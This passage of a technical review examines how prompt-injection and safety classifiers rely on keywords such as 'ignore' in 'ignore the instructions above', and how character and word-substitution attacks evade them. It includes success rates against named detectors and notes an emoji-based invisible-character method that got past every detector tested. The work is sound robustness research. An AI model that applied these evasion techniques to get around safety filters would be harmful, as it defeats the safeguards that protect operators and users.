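In the imaginary training set, let f be +1 when the classifier recognises "ignore" and −1 when it does not. The feature has the correct sign for 90 percent of the texts and the wrong sign for 10 percent, so its average usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose that attackers then disguise the word in every attack. The feature now has the wrong sign for all the attacks, so its average is −1 for those texts and still 0.8 for the harmless ones. The overall average falls to −0.1, which makes the feature slightly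 worse than useless.

Ilyas and colleagues supported the theory with an experiment. They altered images just enough for a classifier to misclassify them, then labelled each image with the wrong class the classifier had chosen. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The faint patterns that had fooled the original classifier must therefore help predict the class in ordinary images too.

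Fragile features and shortcuts overlap, but they are not the same. The word "ignore" in "ignore the instructions above" is fragile because one odd character can hide it, but it is not a shortcut, since it is part of what makes the sentence an attack. The length of a prompt might be a shortcut that survives any change to a single character. The image experiment did not test text, where a perturbation has to replace whole symbols and cannot adjust them slightly. The idea that carries over is that a feature can improve accuracy on ordinary texts and still make a classifier easy to fool.

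Tasawong and colleagues found a similar tension when they tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroyed most of the meaning but kept the vocabulary, and subtracted some of WildGuard's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words raised the average share of flagged prompts that were harmful from 69.2 to 75.0 percent. But the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught fell from 93.6 to 86.3 percent, because the keywords had led to many correct decisions as well as many false alarms.

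### Harmless texts with alarming words

If a detector relies on particular words, harmless texts that contain them should set it off. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to check this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and, separately, in a collection of harmless texts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving a list of trigger words. GPT-4o mini wrote harmless sentences around these, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. The test has 339 harmless texts, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.

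The table shows the share of texts that each open-source detector handled correctly. The last two columns come from other collections.

| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Ordinary harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% |
| Fmops | 5.60% | 34.63% | 93.50% |
| Deepset | 5.31% | 34.06% | 91.50% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% |

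All four scored under 60 percent on NotInject. Every text in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that passed everything would score 100 percent and one that flagged everything would score zero. Li and Liu's comparison with the 50 percent that random guessing would achieve is therefore not very informative. Meta's Llama Guard 3 passed 99.71 percent of the texts but caught only 28.28 percent of the attacks in the same study.

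A detector's score on NotInject is more informative when compared with its score on ordinary harmless texts. ProtectAI v2 passed 86.20 percent of ordinary texts, so its low score on NotInject suggests a specific problem with trigger words or with the kind of sentence that contains them. The other three detectors flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary texts, so their very low scores on NotInject partly reflect a general tendency to flag harmless text.

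ProtectAI v2 passed 76.11 percent of the texts with one trigger word, 47.79 percent of those with two and 46.02 percent of those with three. Adding trigger words seems to have lowered the pass rate, although the mix of topics also changed. Everyday questions made up 58 of the 113 texts with one trigger word, 49 of those with two and 19 of those with three, while technical questions became more common. Topic alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the pass rate fell most between one and two trigger words, where the share of everyday questions changed least.

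Kholkar and Ahuja (*CAPTURE*, 2025) put trigger words into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, including ones for travel, shopping and programming. ProtectAI v2's rate of wrongly flagging these requests ranged from 27.06 percent for programming to 82.27 percent for travel. Whether this detector flags a trigger word therefore depends heavily on the word's context.

Some of the other results in that study are suspicious. InjecGuard, the detector that Li and Liu built, appears to have missed at least 98 percent of the attacks and flagged at least 98 percent of the harmless texts in five of the six settings. Swapping its labels would make it nearly perfect in those settings, so the researchers may have read its output the wrong way round. The same may be true of Fmops, which supposedly flagged nothing in *CAPTURE* although it had flagged more than 94 percent of the texts in NotInject.

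Newer classifiers do better on some tests of this kind. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged 4 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The harmless prompts include "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" means "fail".

XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does more than count keywords. Tasawong and colleagues found that harm-associated words made up 13.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts and 13.5 percent of its harmful ones. Words associated with safe prompts were more common in the harmful ones. A classifier that used only these words could not have distinguished the two groups. WildGuard caught 91.5 percent of the harmful prompts, and 98.4 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A classifier can therefore rely partly on surface features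 and still use context fairly well.

### What happens when the trigger words are removed?

A text that contains "ignore" may set off a false alarm for some other reason, so Li and colleagues removed the trigger words from the 113 NotInject texts that have three of them and ran the detectors again. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Flagged with three trigger words | Flagged after removal | Share of false alarms that disappeared |
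|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 56% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 85% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 9% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 1% |

The trigger words seem to have caused more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's. Prompt Guard 2 had few to begin with, although its predecessor had flagged all 113 of these texts in Li and Liu's study. Deepset's rate fell only from 87.6 to 86.7 percent, a difference of one text, so this detector must be reacting to something other than these words.

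Li and colleagues conclude that surface words, not intent, drive the rejections. The results support that conclusion for two of the five detectors, and more weakly for the others. The test is also flawed because deleting words shortens a sentence and can make it ungrammatical. For example, "Can I ignore this warning?" becomes "Can I this warning?" To show that the trigger words in particular mattered, the researchers would also have to delete three other words from each text and check whether false alarms fell by as much. They report that in a related control, inserting a neutral technical term instead of a trigger word did not raise the refusal rate, but they give no figures.

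The paper's summary of another result is misleading. According to the summary, inserting a single trigger word raised refusal rates by 40 to 50 percent in both specially trained language models and separate detectors. In the paper's results table, only two detectors had increases that large, ProtectAI v2 at 40.1 percentage points and LakeraGuard at 49.4. Refusal rates rose by 4.1 to 21.7 points for the other three detectors, and changes for the trained language models ranged from a fall of 2.65 points to a rise of 12.39. The test texts also contained three trigger words, not one.

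The two sets of figures also use different baselines. The table compares each trained language model with its original version on the same trigger-word texts. It compares each detector's results on those texts with its own results on a separate collection of ordinary texts. If the trained language models were measured the way the detectors were, their largest rise would be 15.93 points, still far below 40.

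The detectors' baseline mixes the effect of trigger words with every other difference between the two collections, such as topic and length. The removal test is more direct because it compares the same texts before and after removal. It gives about 11 points for LakeraGuard instead of 49.4, and about 30 for ProtectAI v2 instead of 40.1. Even so, Li and colleagues kept the claim of "up to 50%" from a single trigger word in the version published at a leading language-technology conference in July 2026.

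The studies' results also differ in smaller ways. Li and Liu's figures imply that LakeraGuard flagged about 20 percent of the texts with three trigger words, while Li and colleagues report 58.5 percent for the same set. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, and its owner may have changed it between the studies. The two studies agree closely on ProtectAI v2, which anyone can download.

Removing words can also reverse a classifier's judgments. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one. After the researchers removed telling words, the score fell below 0.10. If the probes had only lost their evidence, they would have been reduced to guessing, which scores about 0.5. Instead, they usually ranked harmful prompts as safer than harmless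 ones. The removal must have left or created some other difference between the prompts that misled the probes. The result therefore shows that the probes depended heavily on words, but not that words were the only evidence they used.

### Testing whether a classifier uses a feature

A better test would remove a surface feature and leave the meaning alone. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated such a test. Their program first looks for surface features that go with a label in the training data, and then checks whether a trained classifier uses them:

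1. A language model examines training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs the code on labelled texts. It keeps the patterns that are strongly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It examines texts that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern predicts. A classifier that relies on the pattern should make too many errors on these texts.
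4. A language model edits each text as little as possible to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. The program measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The change in step 5 is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The program counts a pattern as one the classifier uses if the average Δp is significantly below zero in a statistical test and the drop exceeds a small minimum, 0.03 in the main experiment. In the toy classifier, changing "ignore" to "disregard" in "Can I ignore this warning?" keeps the meaning but lowers the probability of an attack from 0.88 to 0.12, so Δp is −0.76.

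Ravuru and Srivastava first applied the method to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The program selected ten patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence, which is associated with contradiction. A BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier were trained on the same data, but the first used nine of the patterns and the second used six. We therefore can't tell from the data alone which shortcuts a classifier will learn.

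Neither classifier appeared to use the pattern that, of all ten, was most strongly associated with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that classifiers don't necessarily rely on a strong association in the data. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 percentage points, about as much as removing negative words did. The pattern occurred in only 1 percent of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for the effect to pass the statistical test.

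The study's closest example of a safety classifier was a detector of toxic comments. The BERT and RoBERTa versions both used all ten patterns that the program found. In one set of results for BERT, removing religious words lowered the probability of the toxic label by 43.0 points, and reducing the use of "you" lowered it by 39.7. These figures are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. Relying on religious words is a clear shortcut, because mentioning a religion does not make a comment toxic. The ten patterns also included insults like "idiot", which are often part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

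On film reviews, the program found many words that went with positive or negative labels, but none of those it could test counted as a shortcut. When an edit replaced "excellent" and kept the praise, the classifier's probability hardly changed. These results show that the method does not find shortcuts everywhere and that removing a word is different from removing its meaning.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. The method can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses subtler shortcuts such as tone. Ravuru and Srivastava did not apply it to prompt-injection detectors, so the cruder removal test is still the best causal evidence for those.

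Another approach changes the classifier's internal activity instead of the text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) did this with Qwen3Guard, a current safety classifier. The researchers measured the average shift in its activity when harmful requests used more explicit wording. They then added part of that shift to its activity while it processed other harmful requests with less explicit wording.

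Qwen3Guard had flagged 26 percent of these requests. Adding half of the average shift raised this to 91 percent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers also derived a shift from 450 harmless prompts, so that it could not contain information about harm. Adding half of that shift raised the rate from 26 to 70 percent. The classifier's decision evidently depends on how explicit the wording is, separately from what the user wants. This was one experiment on one classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that information about harm may exist elsewhere in the network.

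### What the evidence leaves open

Attention maps are a popular form of evidence for shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Attention weights control how much a network draws on each token when it updates the vectors for the others. Li and Liu mapped these weights in ProtectAI v2 as it processed the question about ignoring a warning, and the weights for "ignore" were extremely high. But later layers may discount that information, so a high weight does not show that the word caused the decision. In a more direct test, Li and Liu gave an early version of their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and it labelled some of them as attacks.

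False alarms also do not prove that perturbations work by hiding trigger words. The padding and repetition attacks that He and colleagues tested leave the original words in place, and repetition adds more copies of them. Those attacks must have worked for some reason other than the loss of a keyword.

For character injection, the main rival explanation is that unfamiliar tokens disrupt the classifier wherever they occur. The toy classifier treats a broken word as absent, but in a real classifier the fragments can affect the score too. Suppose a strange character breaks up "above" in "Ignore the instructions above", and the fragments contribute −4. The total falls from 3 to −1 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.27, although both key words are intact. If the classifier had been trained on many disguised attacks, fragments might contribute +3 instead. Breaking up "ignore" would then leave a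 total of 2, and the classifier would still flag the text.

The two explanations predict different results. If the classifier relies on a few keywords, breaking up a keyword should have about the same effect as deleting it, and breaking up a neutral word should have little effect. If unfamiliar tokens mislead the classifier, breaking up a neutral word should also change the score, and breaking up a keyword should have a different effect from deleting it.

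The experiments so far do not distinguish between these possibilities. Li and colleagues deleted keywords but did not break them up. Wei and colleagues broke up every word in their phrases, so we cannot tell from their results whether some words mattered more than others. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary by classifier. To find out which one matters in a particular classifier, a developer has to change its input one word at a time and measure the effect on the score.

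## How do robustness tests find the words a classifier depends on?

A robustness test can find the words a classifier depends on by removing each word in turn and measuring how much the score changes. It can then alter the most influential words and check whether the classifier's decision changes. Researchers developed the best-known tests between 2018 and 2020 on ordinary text classifiers, especially ones that label film reviews as positive or negative.

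### Removing one word at a time

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranked words with a leave-one-out formula. Let F(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for the text x. The importance of the word w is

I(w) = F(x) − F(x without w)

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A slow but charming film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. This score and the others in the table are invented.

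| Word removed | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow but charming film | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| slow | A but charming film | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| but | A slow charming film | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| charming | A slow but film | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| film | A slow but charming | 0.78 | 0.02 |

"Charming" ranks first by a wide margin. "Slow" has a negative importance because it counts against the positive label. Removing "charming" also changes the classifier's decision, and in such cases Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. With only two labels, that rise equals the fall in the old label's probability, so the importance of "charming" would double to 1.30 and the order would stay the same.

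The ranking took six queries, one for the full text and one for each word removed, and it required the classifier's scores. A tester who saw only labels would learn that removing "charming" changes the decision, but could not rank the other four words.

A word's importance depends on the other words present. Suppose a classifier works like the toy one in the previous section, but starts every text at −1 and adds 3 for "charming" and 3 for "delightful". In "A charming film", removing "charming" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27, so its importance is 0.61. In "A charming, delightful film", removing it lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.88, so its importance is 0.11, although the classifier gives the word the same weight in both. Removing one word at a time can therefore make two strong words look weak when either is enough to keep the probability high.

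Deleting a word also breaks the grammar, as it did in the trigger-word test, so the missing word may not explain all of the change in score. Jin and colleagues criticise earlier attacks because erasing words produced unnatural sentences, but their own ranking step also relies on deletion.

Other tests replace the word with a placeholder token. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, used the token for unknown words and called the resulting fall in probability the word's saliency. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used the token that marks a hidden word in BERT's original training. Both methods keep the other words in position, but the token may itself affect the score. Like leave-one-out, they need the classifier's scores but not its weights.

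### Ranking words by gradient

A gradient-based ranking leaves the text alone. It uses the model's weights to calculate how sensitive the score is to each number in a word's vector. If replacing a word would change its vector from v to v′, the estimated change in the score is

ΔF ≈ (v′ − v) · ∇F

where ∇F, the gradient, is the slope of the score at v. One calculation covers every word in the text, but the estimate is reliable only for small movements, and exchanging one word for another can move the vector a long way.

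In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) found that using a model's gradients did not produce a better ranking of important words. They tested several rankings on eight collections of texts by misspelling the words each ranking put first. With a neural network that read whole words, their best ranking cut accuracy by an average of 68 percent of its original value, while the gradient ranking cut it by 16 percent. The gradient average is too low because their table lists a 10 percent fall for news items, where accuracy actually fell by 46 percent, from 90.5 to 48.5 percent. Correcting the error raises the average to 21 percent, still less than a third of the best result. These results conflict with the claim by Jin and colleagues that choosing important words is trivial for anyone who can inspect gradients.

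The rankings that did best used only the classifier's output scores. A word's "tail" score compares the output for the text starting at that word with the output for the text after it. For "charming", it compares the outputs for "charming film" and "film". A "head" score does the same with the words that come before, and a combined score adds the two.

### From misspellings to language models

DeepWordBug, the test by Gao and colleagues, misspells each important word by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. In one example, the classifier no longer rated "This film has a special place in my heart" as positive after "place" became "plcae" and "heart" became "herat". The classifier received each misspelled word as the placeholder for unknown words. On Amazon product reviews, up to 30 edits to words chosen by the combined ranking reduced accuracy from 95.5 to 36.2 percent,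 while misspelling randomly chosen words left it at 93.9 percent. The reviews averaged 83 words, so the test could alter more than a third of a typical one.

Ren and colleagues pointed out that a spelling checker could undo such changes, and they turned to synonyms. Their test, PWWS, looks up each word's synonyms in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and finds the one that lowers the score most. It then decides which words to replace first by calculating

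H(w) = φ(w) × ΔP(w)

Here ΔP(w) is the fall in probability that the best synonym causes, and φ(w) is a weight based on the word's saliency. The weights come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each saliency and scales the results to sum to 1. The weights are fairly even as a result. If the saliencies of "charming" and "film" were 0.65 and 0.02, "charming" would get only about 1.9 times (e^0.63) the weight of "film". The order therefore depends heavily on how much each word's best synonym lowers the probability.

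On long film reviews from the website IMDB, PWWS reduced one network's accuracy from 86.55 to 5.50 percent by replacing 3.81 percent of the words. Ranking by saliency alone left accuracy at 9.64 percent but replaced 14.38 percent of the words. This ranking can put a word near the top even if none of its synonyms would mislead the classifier. Replacing words in order from the start of each review did almost as well as saliency, with 10.00 percent accuracy and 15.06 percent of words replaced.

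TextFooler, the test by Jin and colleagues, applies several filters to each replacement:

1. It takes the important words in order, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. For each word, it collects up to 50 others with similar vectors, from a set of vectors designed to place synonyms close together.
3. It keeps those that are the same part of speech, and discards any that change the sentence too much according to a separate model of sentence similarity.
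4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's decision, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word.

In the invented example, TextFooler would start with "charming". If "delightful" gave a score of 0.74 and "endearing" 0.41, it would choose "endearing", and the classifier would rate "A slow but endearing film" as negative.

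A fixed list of synonyms ignores context, so the next tests use a language model to generate replacements. BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, gives BERT the whole sentence and collects the words that BERT predicts are likely in each position. It leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model could just as easily suggest "dog". BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), hides the word and can also insert new ones. Its output was more fluent in one of their comparisons, where TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

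A replacement word can fit a sentence but change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so their method, BAE, also filters candidates by sentence similarity. BERT-Attack removes known antonyms when testing sentiment classifiers, though Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words remain.

The table shows how TextFooler and BERT-Attack affected BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of three collections. The percentages in brackets are the average share of words changed.

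| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
| AG's News, sorted by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% (11.7%) | 15.5% (1.1%) |

On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent by changing 16.7 percent of the words. When Jin and colleagues instead chose the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. TextFooler's ranking had evidently found words that strongly affected BERT's classifications.

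### What a successful test reveals

If a substitution changes the decision but keeps the meaning, the classifier treats two wordings of the same thing differently. That is a fault, but it doesn't show that the original word was a shortcut, since a classifier ought to use a word like "charming".

A successful test does not prove that the classifier depended mainly on the words that were replaced. Li, Ma and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on a classifier that judges how two sentences are related. Its accuracy fell from 85.1 percent to 7.9 percent when the test started with the most important words, and to 20.2 percent when it chose words at random. Starting with the least important words still reduced accuracy to 27.2 percent, though the test had to change 15.0 percent of the words, compared with 8.8 percent when it started with the most important ones. In one version of BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan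 inserted new words without changing the original ones, and accuracy on short film reviews fell from 85.28 to 32.05 percent.

The replacement words must therefore contribute to the errors. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the classifiers' training data. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times, and the median replacement 18 times. The replacements also tended to be associated with the wrong label. The removed words had their highest relative frequency under the correct label 67 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the replacements. A classifier may fail because the text has lost evidence for the correct label, because the new word was rare in the training data, or because the new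 word is evidence for another label.

Comparing replacement with deletion helps separate these causes. In the invented example, the score was 0.15 without "charming" and 0.41 with "endearing", so the new word raised the score, though by less than it should have. If another synonym had lowered the score to 0.05, below the score with no word there, that synonym would have been pushing the review toward "negative".

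### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

These tests assume that the changed text means the same as the original. In one of the successful attacks that Ren and colleagues present, "funny" was replaced with "laughable" in a favourable film review. WordNet lists the words as synonyms, but calling a film laughable is usually an insult, so there was some reason for the classifier's output to change. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that this problem is general. Methods that use WordNet overlook differences between a word's senses, and the usual similarity filters let many unsuitable replacements through.

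The studies that introduced the tests checked the altered text with human readers and reported good results. In Jin and colleagues' study, two judges gave 100 altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92 percent of the time, and rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues, whose much less favourable ratings appear in the first section, objected that people may call two sentences similar because the sentences share most of their words, so they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning.

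Hauser and colleagues highlighted each changed word in a short stretch of text and asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. In a first run, many participants agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added a note to the instructions. In the final results, only 24 percent of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), as did 13 percent of PWWS's, 7 percent of BERT-Attack's and 3 percent of BAE's.

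Most successful attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution passed. If q is the share of substitutions that pass, and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With q at 0.24, an attack has a 24 percent chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8 percent if it changes two, and 1.4 percent if it changes three. The researchers concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

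That estimate assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, which they may not be, since some texts are full of words with good synonyms. If all the acceptable substitutions fell in the same 24 percent of texts, about 24 percent of TextFooler's successes would be valid, however many words each one changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their figures are generous, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. Both effects are plausible, but the study measured neither.

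The more serious difficulty is that changing a text's meaning does not always change its correct label. A review that now says "pleasant" instead of "charming" is less enthusiastic but still positive, so a classifier that calls it negative is wrong. Garg and Ramakrishnan had people judge the sentiment of original and altered reviews from three collections. They identified the intended sentiment in 90.3 to 95.7 percent of the originals and in 79.1 to 83.1 percent of the versions altered by TextFooler. By this measure, most of the altered reviews were still fair tests of a sentiment classifier.

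Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran a larger check and got a worse result. They covered twelve attacks, including misspellings, on three classifiers, and had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label still held for 81 percent of the abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. One attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the scoring, because Asthana and colleagues counted a label as lost if the typical rating was neutral.

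People can also notice that a text has been altered and still understand its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some of them altered using nine word-based attacks. They recognised 60.3 percent of the altered texts as computer-generated. That would matter to an attacker who wanted the changes to go unnoticed, but it does not show that the classifier labelled the texts correctly.

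### How many successes survive stricter rules

TextFooler's limits on how much a text could change were looser than they appeared, because it compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original. A series of small changes could therefore add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0 to 25.0 percent on AG's News and from 90.5 to 49.2 percent on Yelp business reviews.

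In the study described in the first section, Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between an original word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between the original and altered sentences at 0.98, and added an automatic grammar checker. The last two rows of the table are for classifiers that judge how two sentences are related.

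| Texts | TextFooler's success rate | With stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity lowered the success rate the most. When the researchers removed it and kept the other rules, the rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6 to 52.9 percent. Removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6 percent.

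These survival rates depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Hauser and colleagues objected that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude substitutions that people accept. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, they measured success rates of 7.5 percent on AG's News and 11.1 percent on Yelp. Lowering the thresholds to 0.7 and 0.85 raised the rates to 22.5 and 42.6 percent. The 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds must also admit some changes that alter the meaning, because Morris and colleagues chose them as values at which people agreed on average that the meaning had survived.

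A more thorough search also succeeds slightly more often. Under the strict rules, Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's word-by-word search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising versions of a text. The success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6 to 12.0 percent, but the number of queries per review rose from 27 to about 4,400.

So BERT was far more robust to synonyms than the first results implied, but it still failed on changes that should not have mattered. In the study by Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" reversed the classifier's decision on a short review that advised readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

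## How often do perturbations get past safety classifiers in tests?

In published tests, the share of altered texts that get past a safety classifier ranges from under 3 percent to 100 percent. Much of that range comes from differences between classifiers and between kinds of change, but some comes from how researchers count.

In an early test, *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors and altered hateful texts in six ways. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most of the hate speech and is usually right when it flags something. Five of the detectors processed text as whole words, with F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.76. Removing the spaces between words cut those scores to 0.01 or less. The other two processed short runs of characters, and their scores fell from 0.75 each to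 0.54 and 0.56.

The researchers then removed the spaces from nine insulting sentences and added the word "love" to the end of each. Google's Perspective had given the original sentences toxicity scores of 0.88 or more, and this change brought every score below 0.40. Google had already fixed an earlier weakness to misspellings. Misspellings that lowered one sentence's score to 0.20 in 2017 left it at 0.94 a year later, so a test of a commercial service can go out of date quickly.

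### Twenty methods against six detectors

Hackett and colleagues tested six prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors that companies released between 2023 and early 2025, using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They applied twelve kinds of character injection, each in a fixed form that was not adapted to the detector. They also ran eight search methods, including TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The table lists these methods as "word-level", although a few, such as DeepWordBug, misspell words instead of replacing them.

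The table gives the average success rate over the methods in each family. ProtectAI does not train the second version of its classifier to detect jailbreaks, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard detects only jailbreaks, so each has results in only half of its row.

| Detector | Injections, character changes | Injections, word-level changes | Jailbreaks, character changes | Jailbreaks, word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
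| Vijil | 87.95% | 14.76% | 91.67% | 35.58% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.32% | 95.18% | 51.39% | 24.36% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 62.91% | 60.15% | 12.98% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 2.76% | 73.08% | 12.66% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.26% | 67.87% | – | – |
| NeMo Guard | – | – | 72.54% | 65.22% |

Prompt Guard and ProtectAI v2 have opposite weaknesses. Character changes got prompt injections past Prompt Guard 70.44 percent of the time and word-level changes only 2.76 percent, while for ProtectAI v2 the figures were 20.26 and 67.87 percent. Which detector performs better therefore depends on the kind of change tested, and resistance to one kind is a poor guide to resistance to the other.

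Prompt Guard's resistance to new wording may come from flagging most text rather than from understanding it. In Li and Liu's study, it flagged about 73 percent of ordinary harmless texts. A detector that flags so much can still catch an attack reworded to look much more innocent. Strange characters can get past it because they can produce tokens that were rare in its training data. This explanation fits the results, but Hackett and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the differences between detectors to their tokenizers and training data.

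The most effective methods also succeed far more often than the averages. One method, which hides the whole text in invisible characters attached to an emoji, got past every detector every time. Randomly deleting characters worked for only 26.82 percent of injections and 7.95 percent of jailbreaks. The average success rate against ProtectAI v2 was 20.26 percent over twelve methods, but it drops to about 13 percent without the emoji method. An attacker who can choose the method needs only one that gets past the detector and leaves text the language model can still read.

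### Texts that the detectors had already missed

Some of these successes may not be due to the perturbations. The paper's definition of success appears to include texts that a detector had already missed, though this is not explicit, and ProtectAI v1 caught only 38.31 percent of unmodified prompt injections.

Azure Prompt Shield missed 8 of the 78 unmodified jailbreaks. The researchers evidently kept those eight jailbreaks in the total, because the success rates for the eight word-level methods all correspond to whole numbers of jailbreaks out of 78, from 9 to 12. If the eight missed jailbreaks count as successes, as the definition implies, the methods got only about two more past the filter on average. The reported rate of 12.98 percent would then fall to about 3 percent of the jailbreaks that Azure had caught.

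The injection results are harder to correct, because the baselines seem to come from a different set of texts. Hackett and colleagues removed 174 jailbreaks from a collection of 650 attacks, which left 476. Prompt Guard's baseline of 99.85 percent matches 649 out of 650, but no whole number out of 476 gives that figure. The other baselines also fit 650.

The effect of the changes can still be estimated within limits. ProtectAI v1 missed 401 of the 650 attacks. Depending on how many of those were among the 174 that the researchers removed, it had already missed between 48 and 84 percent of the remaining 476 injections. If every text it missed at first also got through after the change, the 77.32 percent success rate for character changes could mean that they had no effect on average, or that they fooled the detector on up to 57 percent of the texts it had caught. The 95.18 percent rate for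 word-level changes is above the whole range of initial miss rates. Under the same assumption, those changes fooled the detector on between 69 and 91 percent of the texts it had caught.

The contrast between Prompt Guard and ProtectAI v2 still holds after this check. Prompt Guard missed only one of the 650 unmodified attacks, so its figures don't have to be corrected. ProtectAI v2 missed 103, which could make up at most 22 percent of the 476, so at least 46 of the 67.87 percentage points for word-level changes must come from the changes themselves.

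The baselines also weaken one of the paper's explanations. Hackett and colleagues suggest that word-level changes work less well on jailbreaks because jailbreaks are longer, so each changed word matters less. Of the four detectors tested on both injections and jailbreaks, ProtectAI v1 and Azure had lower attack success rates for jailbreaks, but Vijil and Prompt Guard had higher ones. ProtectAI v1 and Azure were also the only two that had missed many unmodified injections and few unmodified jailbreaks, which by itself would make their success rates lower for jailbreaks.

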